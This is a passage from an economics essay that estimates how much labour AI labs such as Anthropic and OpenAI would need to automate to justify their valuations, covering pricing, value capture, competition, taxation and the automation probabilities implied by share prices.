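There is no good measure of *f* for the whole economy, but researchers have begun to estimate what AI agents' work would cost if people did it. *AlphaEval* (2026) multiplies the hours a professional would need by the hourly wage, then by 1.3 to cover benefits in the United States. By this method, a ten-hour task at $50 an hour is worth $650, and an agent that charged $130 for it would have an *f* of 0.2. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) puts a market price on office tasks. Practitioners priced about a fifth of the tasks based on similar work they had outsourced, and three experts estimated the rest.

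Such figures give *f* for a particular task. Averaging them would not give a reliable *f* for all work, because test tasks differ from the work people are paid to do, as *Work Agents* (2026) notes. An agent's bill also doesn't include the cost of people describing the task, checking the result and fixing mistakes. If the agent charges $65 for the $650 task and someone spends two hours checking the result, at a cost of $130, the agent has replaced only $520 of human work. *f* is then 0.125, rather than the 0.1 calculated without the checking.

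Supervision can also limit how much AI work a customer buys. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) models teams in which human developers can oversee only so many agents. Agents beyond that number do no work and cost nothing, so the lab earns nothing from them. The lab's revenue from such a team therefore depends on the customer continuing to employ developers.

Setting up an AI system can cost a great deal before it does any work. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) uses a default fixed cost of about $3.5 million to build and maintain a system over its life. The system would have to replace more than $17 million of pay to keep that cost to a fifth of the pay replaced. A large bank could replace that much, but most small firms could not. General-purpose models that need little adaptation should lower this barrier.

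Today's subscription prices suggest a much lower *f* than 0.2. Peterson uses $240 a year as a typical price per business user. If the subscription does a tenth of an $80,000 job, the employer pays $240 for work that used to cost $8,000, so *f* is 0.03. If half of the spending reaches the labs, automating all the world's work at that price would bring them $1.5 trillion a year, about half of what the main case requires. The labs would therefore have to charge much more for replacing a worker than they now charge for an assistant. One way to do so is to charge by usage, which already brings in most of Anthropic's revenue.

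Even then, usage can grow much faster than revenue. Peterson cites figures from Vercel, a cloud platform for developers. The number of OpenAI tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) used on the platform nearly doubled between June and July 2026, but their total value at published prices rose by only about 15%, so the value per token fell by about 40%. This is weak evidence of a general trend, because it covers one month on one platform whose customers can switch models easily. But if prices keep falling like this, perhaps because of competition between labs, the required revenue will represent more and more work.

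Prices may fall less for AI that does highly paid work. Damodaran expects the cost of basic AI products to fall, but thinks the cost of products that replace highly paid workers will be harder to reduce, because each improvement may need more computing. If so, labs could earn more for each dollar of a lawyer's or engineer's pay they replace than for each dollar of a clerk's. They would then need to automate less of the world's labour to reach the required revenue, but a larger share of the automated work would be in high-paying jobs.

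### Revenue that replaces no labour

The formula treats every dollar of the labs' revenue as payment for work that people would otherwise have done. That is an overstatement, because customers also pay for other things. Let *d* be the share of revenue that comes from replacing labour:

*a* = *d* × *R* / (*W* × *f* × *s*)

If *d* is one half, the 28% in the main case falls to 14% and the 7% falls to less than 4%.

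Much of the labs' revenue comes from tools that people use at work. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the biggest reason for the company's growth. Claude Code's revenue run rate passed $2.5 billion in February 2026, when Anthropic's total was $14 billion. Claude Code and enterprise customers together provided more than half of Anthropic's revenue.

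These sales do not measure how many programmers the tool has replaced. Suppose a firm employs ten programmers and the tool lets each of them produce 25% more. The firm may keep all ten and get more software if it has unfinished projects, or it can manage with eight if it needs no more software than before. The lab receives the same fee either way, so estimating *d* requires both the labs' accounts and evidence about employers' demand for software.

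AI also does work that nobody would have paid a person to do. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) argues that cheap agents could let clients hand over even minor tasks, and that lower costs need not reduce total spending on labour. A shop owner might pay $2 for AI to translate every customer review, but would never have paid a translator $500 to do it. The formula with *f* at 0.2 would count that $2 as $10 of lost pay, even though no translator lost work.

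Consumer subscriptions and advertising are easier to separate. By February 2026, over 50 million people subscribed to OpenAI's consumer plans, and businesses were paying for 9 million users. Peterson calculates that 200 million consumers and 100 million business users would bring in $52.8 billion a year at current prices. OpenAI projects that advertising will bring in another $100 billion a year in 2030. Together, subscriptions and advertising would provide about 44% of the $347 billion OpenAI needs in Peterson's most favourable case and 12% of the $1.32 trillion it needs in the main case.

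The more revenue a price requires, the smaller the share that can come from sources like these. In the main case, OpenAI would have to earn more than $1 trillion a year from other sources, and most of that would probably come from businesses paying for AI to do work. Anthropic already depends on such customers. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* quotes a forecast that only 5.4% of American internet users will use Claude in 2026, compared with 36.6% for ChatGPT.

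Applying the formula to current revenue shows roughly how much it overstates automation. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in about $118 billion a year. If they earned 10 cents for every dollar of pay for the work they automated, they would already have automated work worth about $1.2 trillion of pay a year, or nearly 2% of the world's labour. It seems much more likely that a large part of this revenue comes from people using AI to help with their jobs, or from work that nobody did before.

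The formula can also miss some automation. A company that runs a free model on its own computers may replace workers without paying any lab. Labs also use AI for their own research and programming. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core of Anthropic's business plan as using AI to build better AI. That work can replace researchers and programmers without directly bringing in revenue. Today these omissions are probably smaller than the overstatement, but they could grow if free models become good enough for most office work.

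### Knowledge work and physical work

Most of what the labs sell helps with or replaces knowledge work, which consists mainly of handling information. Earlier machines mostly replaced physical effort, but *AI and the Economy* (2026) points out that AI increasingly replaces mental work such as data analysis, translation and document review. Automating all knowledge work would not necessarily mean automating most labour.

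Knowledge work's share of world pay is uncertain, partly because many jobs mix it with physical work. A nurse, for example, writes notes and lifts patients. Suppose a quarter of the world's workers do mainly knowledge work. If they earn twice as much as other workers on average, they receive 40% of all pay, and if they earn three times as much, they receive half. These inputs are illustrative, but knowledge workers are concentrated in rich countries and well-paid jobs, so their share of pay is much larger than their share of jobs.

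In the main case, the labs would have to automate 28% of all labour. With knowledge work at 40% of pay, that would mean automating 70% of knowledge work if AI replaced no physical work. An investor could therefore expect AI to take over most knowledge work without expecting it to take over most labour. In the case that requires only $733 billion in revenue, the labs would have to automate about 18% of knowledge work.

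ION Analytics cites an estimate that professional services, such as law, accounting and consulting, will be worth $7.4 trillion by 2027. It calculates that $55 billion, then Anthropic's revenue goal for that year, would be only 0.7% of that. But if Anthropic received 10 cents for each dollar of services it replaced, $55 billion in revenue would mean replacing about 7% of the industry's services. The share of all such work would be smaller, because the industry estimate excludes the many accountants, lawyers and analysts who work inside other companies.

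The labs' revenue would also be limited if they automated only knowledge work. If knowledge work accounts for 40% of world labour income and the labs collect 10 cents per dollar of pay, automating all of it would bring in $4 trillion a year. That is enough for the $2.79 trillion in Peterson's main case, but not for the $5.3 trillion that the most recent prices require under the same financial assumptions. To reach $5.3 trillion, the labs would have to charge more, find other income or earn money from physical work too.

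AI labs may earn less from automating physical work. Suppose a warehouse replaces a worker paid $40,000 a year with a robot that costs $20,000 a year. The robot's maker has to pay for motors, batteries and repairs, and might pass only $2,000 a year on to the lab that supplied the model. The lab would then receive 5 cents per dollar of the worker's wage, half as much as in the Larkfield example, even though the customer pays far more relative to that wage.

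Robot makers may also not need an AI lab's models. Peterson describes how Figure, which develops humanoid robots, found that OpenAI's broad aims did not fit its need for models designed for its own machines. SoftBank owns robotics businesses and shares in OpenAI, but Peterson found no disclosed arrangement for OpenAI to earn money from those robots. If most robot makers build their own models, machines could take over the physical half of the world's work while adding almost nothing to OpenAI's or Anthropic's revenue.

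## Estimate what a lab would be worth if most labour were automated

A lab in a fully automated economy could be worth far more or far less than today's prices, depending on its *value capture*, the share of a technology's economic benefit that its seller keeps as revenue or profit. Customers, rivals and suppliers might keep nearly all of the benefit, so automating most labour would not guarantee a lab the revenue needed to justify its current price.

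Suppose that in 2036 AI and robots do work that would have earned people $60 trillion, out of the $100 trillion they would otherwise earn that year. A lab is then worth:

$60 trillion × *f* × *s* × *m* × 15

As before, *f* is the price of AI work as a fraction of the pay it replaces. Here *s* is the share of customers' spending that reaches one lab, rather than two, and *m* is that lab's free cash flow margin. The 15 is a *capitalisation factor*, the number of years' cash flow that a buyer would pay for the company. It lies between the 13 and 25 used in the earlier calculations.

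| | Low capture | Middle | High capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price as a fraction of pay (*f*) | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Lab's share of spending (*s*) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Free cash flow margin (*m*) | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Lab's yearly revenue | $0.3tn | $3tn | $9tn |
| Lab's yearly free cash flow | $30bn | $750bn | $3.6tn |
| Value in 2036 | $0.45tn | $11.3tn | $54tn |
| Value today at a 10% discount rate | $0.17tn | $4.3tn | $20.8tn |
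| Value today at a 15% discount rate | $0.11tn | $2.8tn | $13.3tn |

The middle column uses the earlier assumptions that AI work costs a fifth of human pay and that half the spending reaches OpenAI and Anthropic, and it splits that half equally between them. None of the values includes cash the lab earns before 2036.

Machines do the same amount of work in every column, but the high-capture lab is worth six to nine times Anthropic's market price on 4 December, which was about $2.2 trillion. The low-capture lab is worth less than a tenth of that price.

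Multiplying *f*, *s* and *m* gives the cash a lab keeps from each dollar of pay it replaces. That is 6 cents in the high case, 1.25 cents in the middle case and 0.05 cents in the low case. A buyer at the December price needs Anthropic to keep about 0.6 cents to earn 10% a year, and 1 cent to earn 15%.

If AI doesn't reach the same $60 trillion until 2046, the middle value at a 10% discount rate drops from $4.3 trillion to $1.7 trillion, which is below the December price. Very fast economic growth could also lower every value in the table by raising interest rates.

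### Falling prices and rival models

The high case assumes that employers pay half as much for AI work as they would have paid people. Prices have been falling much too fast for a lab to count on that. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did it for 0.04 cents a question.

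*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower fall, of five- to tenfold a year. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to the price of real work. But even if the price falls only fivefold a year, an AI that first does a job for 50% of a worker's pay will do it for 2% two years later.

The cost of achieving a given score drops by 66% a quarter soon after a model first reaches it, but by only 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that labs can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition and better technology bring the price down. If so, a lab's profit would depend on staying ahead of its competitors.

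So far the leading labs have managed this, and their revenue has grown rapidly even as the price of any given ability has fallen steeply. Customers kept moving to better models and giving them harder work. This will be more difficult to sustain as AI takes over most paid work, because fewer harder jobs will remain. Once a model does bookkeeping without mistakes, for example, the next model can improve on little except price. A high *f* is therefore easier to believe during the transition to automation than after it, but a capitalisation factor of 15 assumes that the profit lasts for many years.

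*Open-weight* models also push prices down. Their developers publish the trained model, so anyone with suitable computers can run it without paying the developer for each use. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trail the most capable models by a year or less. Companies can therefore expect that a free model will do much of what they now pay a lab for within about a year.

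The gap in chat rankings is also small. In March, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, was 79 points behind Anthropic on the Arena leaderboard, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). A gap of that size means people would prefer the Anthropic model's answer about 61% of the time.

However, a model that is slightly more accurate at each step can be much more reliable on a long job. If one model gets each step right 99% of the time and another 98%, the first completes a hundred steps without error almost three times as often. An employer replacing a whole worker might pay a great deal for that difference. Stanford HAI also found that the gap between open and closed models reopened in 2025, after nearly disappearing the year before.

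Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they look, because the leading labs are also making any given level of performance cheaper to run. This is a good reason to expect labs to keep their customers, but a weaker reason to expect high revenue, since a lab that defends its market by cutting prices 13-fold must sell 13 times as much work to earn the same revenue. In the formula, the argument supports a high *s* and perhaps a decent *m*, but not a high *f*.

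Peterson adds that a free model still needs computers, private training data and systems to serve customers. Developers may also stop publishing their models once those models are nearly as good as the best. That seems plausible, because giving away a model makes more commercial sense for a company trying to catch up than for one that could charge for a leading model.

### Suppliers and distributors

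The economist David Teece argued in 1986 that inventors often lose the profit from a successful invention. According to Teece, who profits depends on how easily others can copy the invention and on who owns the *complementary assets*, such as factories, sales networks and repair services, that a company needs to sell it. One of Teece's examples is EMI, the British music and electronics company that introduced the CT scanner in the early 1970s. EMI left the business within a decade, because competitors could copy the scanner and established medical suppliers such as General Electric were better placed to provide the training and maintenance that hospitals needed.

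AI labs need chips, electricity, data centres and access to customers. The suppliers of these can charge more when what they supply is scarcer than the other things needed, including good models. Suppose several equally good labs want to rent the only available data centre, and each could use it to earn $10 billion a year before rent. They will bid the rent up to nearly $10 billion, so the owner will take almost all the profit. If there are plenty of data centres but only one lab has a model that can do the work, the rent will fall to roughly what a data centre costs to build and run, and the lab will keep the rest of the $10 billion.

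Chips are currently scarce, and several labs have good models. Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) reports that Nvidia had record revenue of $81.6 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 fiscal year, $75.2 billion of it from data centres. That is about three times what OpenAI and Anthropic together took in in the third quarter of 2026. Wang and Chen think that revenue and margins substantially support the largest listed suppliers of AI infrastructure, but they count highly valued private model companies among the parts of the industry that look most like a bubble.

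If robots can build chip factories and power stations, chips and electricity could become plentiful. More of the profit might then go to owners of things that extra labour cannot produce, such as well-placed land and mineral deposits. A lab could do most of the world's office work and still pay much of its income to landowners.

Distribution is a separate problem. Peterson points out that the cloud companies that sell the labs' models also supply the labs' computing power and may develop rival models. Microsoft is in an especially strong position because it keeps access to OpenAI's technology through 2032 under the October 2025 agreement described by Fortune (2025). That includes any *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), loosely AI that is generally smarter than people, once an independent panel has verified it. If OpenAI built a system that could replace most office workers before then,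 Microsoft could offer it to the many businesses that already buy its software.

### How much innovators usually keep

The best-known estimate of how much value innovators capture comes from the Yale economist William Nordhaus. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he studied American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001 and concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of the benefit their innovations brought to society. Customers received most of the rest through lower prices.

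Nordhaus used the link between productivity and profit to estimate how much of the gain from an innovation the innovator keeps. When an innovation lowers a company's costs, the company can keep the saving as profit or pass it on by cutting its price. If companies usually kept the savings, profits would rise strongly whenever productivity grew quickly. Profits rose only slightly at such times, so he inferred that innovators initially kept about 7% of the gain. He also assumed that imitation by rivals erodes these extra profits by about 20% a year.

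The low total follows from those two figures. Suppose an innovation saves society $1 every year for ever. At a discount rate of 9%, that is worth $1 / 0.09, or about $11.11 today. The innovator keeps 7 cents in the first year and a fifth less in each later year, which is worth $0.07 / (0.09 + 0.20), or 24 cents today. That is 2.2% of $11.11.

A lab could be worth $1 trillion or more even if innovators keep only 2.2% of the benefit. Suppose the machines that do $60 trillion of work a year cost $10 trillion a year to build and run, so society gains $50 trillion a year. Innovators would keep $1.1 trillion of that gain. At 15 times yearly cash flow, their businesses would be worth $16.5 trillion in 2036. A lab with a quarter of that would be worth $4.1 trillion then and between $1 trillion and $1.6 trillion today, depending on the discount rate.

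Anthropic's valuations in May and at its listing, $965 billion and $1.5 trillion, are therefore consistent with full automation in which innovators capture their usual historical share of the value. The December price requires a somewhat larger share. But the calculation gives one lab a quarter of all innovators' profits, which is generous because chip designers, robot makers and software companies are innovators too. It also values replaced workers' time at their old pay. If they find nothing useful to do with that time, society gains less than $50 trillion.

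Nordhaus's 2% estimate is an average across the whole economy, and individual companies can capture a far larger share of the value they create. The average is therefore a good starting point for an innovation we know nothing else about. But we know something about AI labs' costs and competitors, and some of it suggests that they would capture more than 2%.

### The case for high capture

Building one of the best models has become so expensive that it limits how many companies can try. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, about 90 times as much. A newcomer would have to raise comparable sums before it had any customers. If only three or four companies can afford to compete, each may be able to charge well above its costs.

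But expensive entry doesn't prevent price wars among existing companies. Airlines need costly aircraft but often compete away their profits, because a seat sold at a low fare earns more than an empty one. A lab that has already trained a model and rented its computers has a similar reason to cut prices when demand is weak. Anthropic cannot cancel most of its computing contracts, which strengthens that reason.

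But customers may be reluctant to switch. In *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!*, Damodaran expects closed models to give their sellers more pricing power. He also suggests that products built around a client's own data will be harder to displace, particularly if the client guards that data closely. An AI that has handled a company's accounts and contracts for five years may be as hard to replace as an experienced employee.

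The strongest reason to expect a lab to capture a large share of the value is that AI may speed up its own development. Peterson reports that OpenAI has made building an automated AI researcher a business goal. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic goes further in its listing documents, claiming that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI.

Suppose the leading lab is six months ahead of its closest rival, and its latest model doubles the speed of its research. In the six months before the rival reaches the same point, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in a year, so the gap between their models doubles. The gap doubles again each time a new model doubles the speed of research.

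The rival would still reach the leader's current capability in six months, though. Whether the leader can charge much more depends on what customers need. A drug company racing for a patent would pay heavily for a model that is far more capable today, but a firm that processes invoices could wait six months and pay less. Self-improvement is therefore a stronger reason to expect high capture in research and other competitive work than in routine jobs, which would make up much of the $60 trillion.

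A lab with a very large lead might also stop selling its best model and use it to run its own businesses. It would then compete with its former customers and could take much more of their revenue than it earned as their supplier. Altman once suggested that OpenAI might "capture the light cone of all future value in the universe". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, quotes that remark beside a calculation that would value OpenAI at $30.9 trillion, using the economist Anton Korinek's assumptions about its share. Mowshowitz does not think anyone can base a valuation on such a figure.

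Altman later gave a reason to expect a lab to capture less. In a letter published by OpenAI (2025), he wrote that the company's old limits on investors' returns made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". If there are many such companies, the high case is unlikely for any one of them. But he was arguing for a change that investors wanted, so the letter is not neutral evidence.

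### Limits on investors' returns

If a lab captures much of the value of automated labour, its shareholders benefit only if they get to keep the profit. For several years, OpenAI's investors accepted a cap on their returns. The cap was 100 times the investment for the first outside investors, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps for later ones (OpenAI, 2019). Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. Someone who invested $10 million in the first round could receive at most $1 billion, even if the stake would otherwise have been worth $50 billion. Fortune (2024) reported that investors might receive nothing from AGI, which lay outside the terms of their deals.

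Those terms no longer apply. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) announced in October 2025 that OpenAI had completed its restructuring. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own ordinary stock that rises in value in proportion to the company. Musk sued to undo the change, but a judge dismissed the case in May 2026 after a jury found that he had filed it too late (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*). An investor who buys OpenAI shares today can therefore profit from extreme outcomes that the cap would have excluded.

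Shareholders would still give up something in those outcomes, because the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a *warrant*, a right to obtain more shares later, along with 26% of the company. The warrant pays out if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6% a year. The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, so the whole company was worth about $500 billion and the threshold is about $5 trillion, before counting any new shares. The middle and high cases both exceed it. OpenAI describes the additional stake as significant but does not give its size.

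Other investors have claims on part of OpenAI's income. Microsoft receives a share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030, up to a capped total, under an amendment that Peterson dates to April 2026. Peterson also cites an Axios report that outside investors in the OpenAI Deployment Company, a services business that OpenAI controls, have a minimum return of 17.5%. Their profits are capped, so OpenAI would keep most of the gains if the business did extremely well.

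OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, whose directors must under Delaware law balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. The directors could delay a profitable model because it seemed dangerous, or charge poor countries less, and outside shareholders would find it hard to stop them. The OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's board. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to stay largely in control through a special class of share, and thinks the company plays down in its listing documents how much it would sacrifice for safety. These duties probably have little effect on today's share prices, but they could matter a great deal for a lab that earned trillions of dollars while most people had lost their jobs.

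### Taxation and nationalisation

Governments can tax a lab's profit regardless of what rights the company's documents give shareholders. If the tax rate on profits rose from 21%, the current American federal rate, to 60%, shareholders would keep 40 cents of each dollar of profit instead of 79, and the lab's value would roughly halve. A tax on AI revenue would hurt low-margin labs most. A 5% revenue tax that a lab could not pass on to its customers would take half its cash flow at a 10% margin, but an eighth at a 40% margin.

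Damodaran expects that as AI shareholders get richer, demands will grow for wealth taxes, higher taxes on large incomes and perhaps a special tax on income from AI. *Change is easy, making money off change is difficult!* also predicts rules reserving some jobs for people and, in some countries, requiring employers to keep paying the workers they replace. Such payments would limit what labs could charge. An employer who still owes a replaced worker half of a $60,000 salary saves money only if the AI costs less than $30,000, so *f* cannot exceed 0.5 while the payments last.

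These risks are linked to automation. Damodaran notes that the futures with the largest market for AI are also those in which the most people lose well-paid jobs. Governments that now depend heavily on taxing wages would need other revenue, and the labs would be an obvious source. Someone valuing a lab in the high case should therefore assume much heavier taxes than companies pay today.

A government might also take over a lab completely, perhaps because it thought the technology too important to leave in private hands. If the chance of a takeover without compensation is 2% a year, the chance that shareholders still own the lab after ten years is 82%. A buyer at that point would face the same risk, and so would pay about 11.5 times yearly cash flow instead of 15. Together, these effects would lower the lab's value today by 37%. Compensation would reduce the loss, but a government is unlikely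 to pay shareholders $54 trillion, nearly half of the world's yearly output in 2025.

Even profits that shareholders keep might not be worth much to them. OpenAI used to warn investors that it was "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world", and advised them to treat their investment as something like a donation. The warning applied to the company's old structure, but the problem remains. If machines make most goods nearly free, an extra million dollars may add little to an investor's life. But someone who lives on a salary might need the money far more if automation eliminated that salary. Investors who take the first view will pay very little for what a lab might earn after automation, even if they think automation is likely. The price they offer will mostly reflect futures in which people still do most of the work.

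## Ask what probability of automation the price implies

Anthropic's listing price of $1.5 trillion is consistent with almost any estimate of the probability of automation, from zero to above 50%. It does rule out some combinations of probability and payoff, and a higher price would rule out more.

### A low price as evidence against automation

When Anthropic was worth only about $4 billion, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, used its price to argue that investors did not expect machines to take over human work. By "transformative AGI" they meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which is a stricter standard than automating more than half of the world's paid work. They supposed that such AI would be worth $100 trillion a year, and that Anthropic would have a 10% chance of capturing 10% of that value for ten years:

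$100 trillion × 10% × 10% × 10 = $10 trillion

Anthropic's valuation was less than a thousandth of this amount. They took the gap as imperfect evidence that its investors did not expect the company to both invent such AI by 2043 and capture the value.

At $1.5 trillion, the same arithmetic implies a 15% chance that the technology arrives, up from 0.04% in 2023. If Anthropic wins, meaning that it captures 10% of the value for ten years, it earns $100 trillion. Even if the company's entire value came from that possibility, its price would imply only a 1.5% chance of winning. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave Anthropic a one in ten chance of winning if the technology arrived, so the implied chance of the technology arriving is ten times as high.

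These figures leave out discounting, as the essay acknowledges. The table assumes that the income arrives over the ten years after 2036.

| Discount rate | Value today of winning | Implied chance that Anthropic wins | Implied chance of the technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100tn | 1.5% | 15% |
| 10% | $24tn | 6% | 63% |
| 15% | $12tn | 12% | Over 100% |

For a buyer who requires 15% a year, the implied probability is above 100%, which is impossible, so at least one of the other inputs must be wrong. The one-in-ten chance of winning was reasonable for a small company in 2023 but looks too low for one of the two leading labs. Raising it to one in two lowers the implied chance of the technology to 13% at a 10% discount rate and 24% at 15%.

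If Anthropic captured 10% of $100 trillion, it would receive $10 trillion a year, nearly three times the cash flow of the high-capture lab described earlier. Assuming a smaller payoff would raise the implied probability of automation. But Anthropic already sells $68 billion of AI a year, and any value that business would have without automation lowers the probability.

Discounting also changes the probability that the 2023 price implied. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that if the technology came by 2043, it would probably come close to that year. If it were certain to arrive, ten years of income starting two decades later, discounted at 10% a year, would have made Anthropic worth about $900 billion. A price of $4 billion then implies a 0.45% chance. This is close to the 0.4% that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculated by multiplying the chances of ten necessary steps, from better algorithms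 to the avoidance of major wars. The price still supports their conclusion that investors thought such AI very unlikely, but it doesn't show that investors were more sceptical than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders.

The price has since risen about 370-fold. A probability can rise that much only if it starts below 0.3%. Anyone who already gave automation a 1% chance in 2023 must therefore explain most of the increase in some other way, such as Anthropic's sales.

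### Different beliefs, same price

The Larkfield example solved for a single probability because it fixed the company's value in each of two futures. Buyers of Anthropic's shares can disagree about those values too. With *p* as the probability of each future and *V* as the company's value in it, in today's money, the price is:

*P* = *p*₁ × *V*₁ + *p*₂ × *V*₂ + *p*₃ × *V*₃ + …

This is one equation with many unknowns. Three invented buyers, Ahmed, Beth and Carla, would all pay $1.5 trillion for the whole company:

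| Buyer | If AI automates most labour | If Anthropic succeeds without that | Chance that the shares are worthless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | Gives this no chance | 75% chance of $2tn | 25% |
| Beth | 1% chance of $100tn | 25% chance of $2tn | 74% |
| Carla | 10% chance of $10tn | 25% chance of $2tn | 65% |

Automation accounts for two thirds of what Beth and Carla pay, although Beth thinks there is only a 1% chance of profiting from it. A fourth buyer could think automation likely and pay the same price. This buyer might give automation a 60% chance but expect Anthropic to be worth only $2 trillion if it happens, with a 15% chance of the same value otherwise.

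Carla's 10% is also the chance that AI becomes able to do the work, customers buy it from Anthropic, and shareholders keep the profit. If she puts the chances of these three things at 20%, 50% and 100%, their product is 10%. The product is also 10% if she puts them at 80%, 25% and 50%, but then she thinks automation is very likely and that she probably won't profit from it. Interest rates avoid part of this problem because they don't depend on which lab wins.

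Kurz and colleagues object to ordinary valuations for this reason. An analyst who chooses a single growth rate has put every such probability into "one opaque number", so two analysts who disagree cannot find out why. They propose estimating a separate probability for each milestone. That would make investors' beliefs much clearer, but only if someone asks the investors, because the price still contains only the total.

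A range is easier to defend than a single figure. Let *A* be Anthropic's average value across all futures in which AI automates most labour, and *N* its average value across all the others. The implied chance of automation is then:

(*P* − *N*) / (*A* − *N*)

The table uses the middle and high values of a lab under automation, $4.3 trillion and $20.8 trillion, both at a 10% discount rate.

| *N*, value without automation | $1.5tn price, *A* = $4.3tn | $1.5tn price, *A* = $20.8tn | $2.2tn price, *A* = $4.3tn | $2.2tn price, *A* = $20.8tn |
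|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 35% | 7% | 51% | 11% |
| $0.5tn | 26% | 5% | 45% | 8% |
| $1tn | 15% | 3% | 36% | 6% |
| $1.5tn | 0% | 0% | 25% | 4% |

The only entry above one half assumes Anthropic would be worthless without automation, which is hard to believe of a company that sold $17 billion of AI in a quarter. Damodaran's October valuation fits the bottom row. If Anthropic received 5 cents for each dollar of pay replaced, the valuation's forecast revenue of nearly $1 trillion would mean AI was doing about a fifth of the world's paid work. A buyer who accepts that forecast would still need some chance of automation to justify the price on 4 December.

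The implied chance of automation is very sensitive to ordinary movements in the share price. Anthropic's shares fell from a peak of $115 to $76 within a week of the listing, and the cause of the last and sharpest drop was unclear, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026). If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion without automation and $4.3 trillion with it, the fall from $115 to $76 cut the implied chance from 32% to 11%.

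A higher price doesn't always imply a higher chance of automation. In the low-capture case, competition means Anthropic would be worth only $170 billion today if automation were certain. If it were worth $2 trillion without automation, the $1.5 trillion price would imply a 27% chance of automation, and the price would fall as investors became more confident that automation was coming.

### Uncertain growth

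Most of the reverse valuations above assume that revenue follows a single path for ten years. Buyers don't know which path revenue will take, and their uncertainty raises the value of a share even when their average growth forecast stays the same.

If Anthropic's revenue grows from $68 billion by 30% a year, it reaches $937 billion in ten years. If growth is instead equally likely to be 20% or 40% a year for all ten years, the average forecast is still 30%, but revenue ends at either $421 billion or $1.97 trillion, an average of $1.19 trillion. If the company's value is proportional to its final revenue, this uncertainty makes it worth 27% more. If the two possibilities are 10% and 50%, average revenue is $2.05 trillion and the company is worth more than twice as much as it would be with certain 30% growth. This happens because growth compounds, so faster growth adds more to final revenue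 than equally slower growth takes away.

A high price can therefore reflect uncertainty about growth without any belief in automation. If AI earns 5 cents per dollar of pay it replaces, even $1.97 trillion of revenue corresponds to AI doing about 39% of the world's paid work. But ten years of 50% growth gives $3.9 trillion, which corresponds to 78%. A buyer who takes that possibility seriously is giving a real chance to the automation of most labour, whether or not they describe it that way.

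Pastor and Veronesi (2004) used this idea in *Was There a Nasdaq Bubble in the Late 1990s?* to defend the prices of internet shares against critics who had calculated that the companies' earnings would have to grow implausibly fast. They argued that such calculations treat growth as known. In their example, investors require a 20% return and pay 50 times next year's dividend. The steady-growth formula used earlier for revenue multiples then requires a known growth rate of 18% a year for ever, since 1 / (0.20 − 0.18) = 50. If investors instead think that all rates within a range are equally likely, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, an average growth rate of only 13.06% is enough to justify the same price.

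This example exaggerates the effect. Its growth rates range from about 6.1% to 19.99%, and the formula gives enormous values as growth approaches the required return. Growth in the top percentage point of that range has a 7% chance of occurring but accounts for more than 60% of the price.

Pastor and Veronesi's full model is more careful because it lets competitors arrive at any time and end a company's unusual profits. They used it to work out how much uncertainty would justify Nasdaq prices at the peak on 10 March 2000, and judged the answer "high but plausible". They checked this mainly against volatility, since news should move a company's shares a lot when investors are very unsure about its growth. The uncertainty that justified the prices also implied swings close to the actual ones.

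Without such a check, the theory could be used to justify nearly any price. The Nasdaq's collapse doesn't refute it, because people who buy a small chance of a great success will usually be disappointed. The large swings in Anthropic's share price during its first weeks of trading fit the theory, but index-fund purchases and a limited supply of shares could also have caused them.

The theory also predicts that AI companies' valuations should fall relative to their earnings as AI's economic importance becomes clearer, according to Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025), which draws on Pastor and Veronesi's work. Anthropic's revenue multiple fell between September 2025 and its listing, which fits this prediction, but the company's larger size could explain the fall equally well.

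### Rare large gains

Venture investors expect most of the startups they back to disappoint. A fund might put $10 million into each of 20 startups. If 14 fail, five return only what the fund paid, and one returns 40 times as much, the fund turns $200 million into $450 million. The fund would have been right to invest in all 20, but anyone who inferred that it expected each one to succeed would be wrong.

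In 1999 the fund manager Bill Miller defended Amazon's price in similar terms, telling *Barron's* that "being wrong isn't very costly, and being right has a high payoff" (quoted in Pastor and Veronesi). Amazon's shares lost more than 90% of their value over the next two years, then rose to many times their 1999 price.

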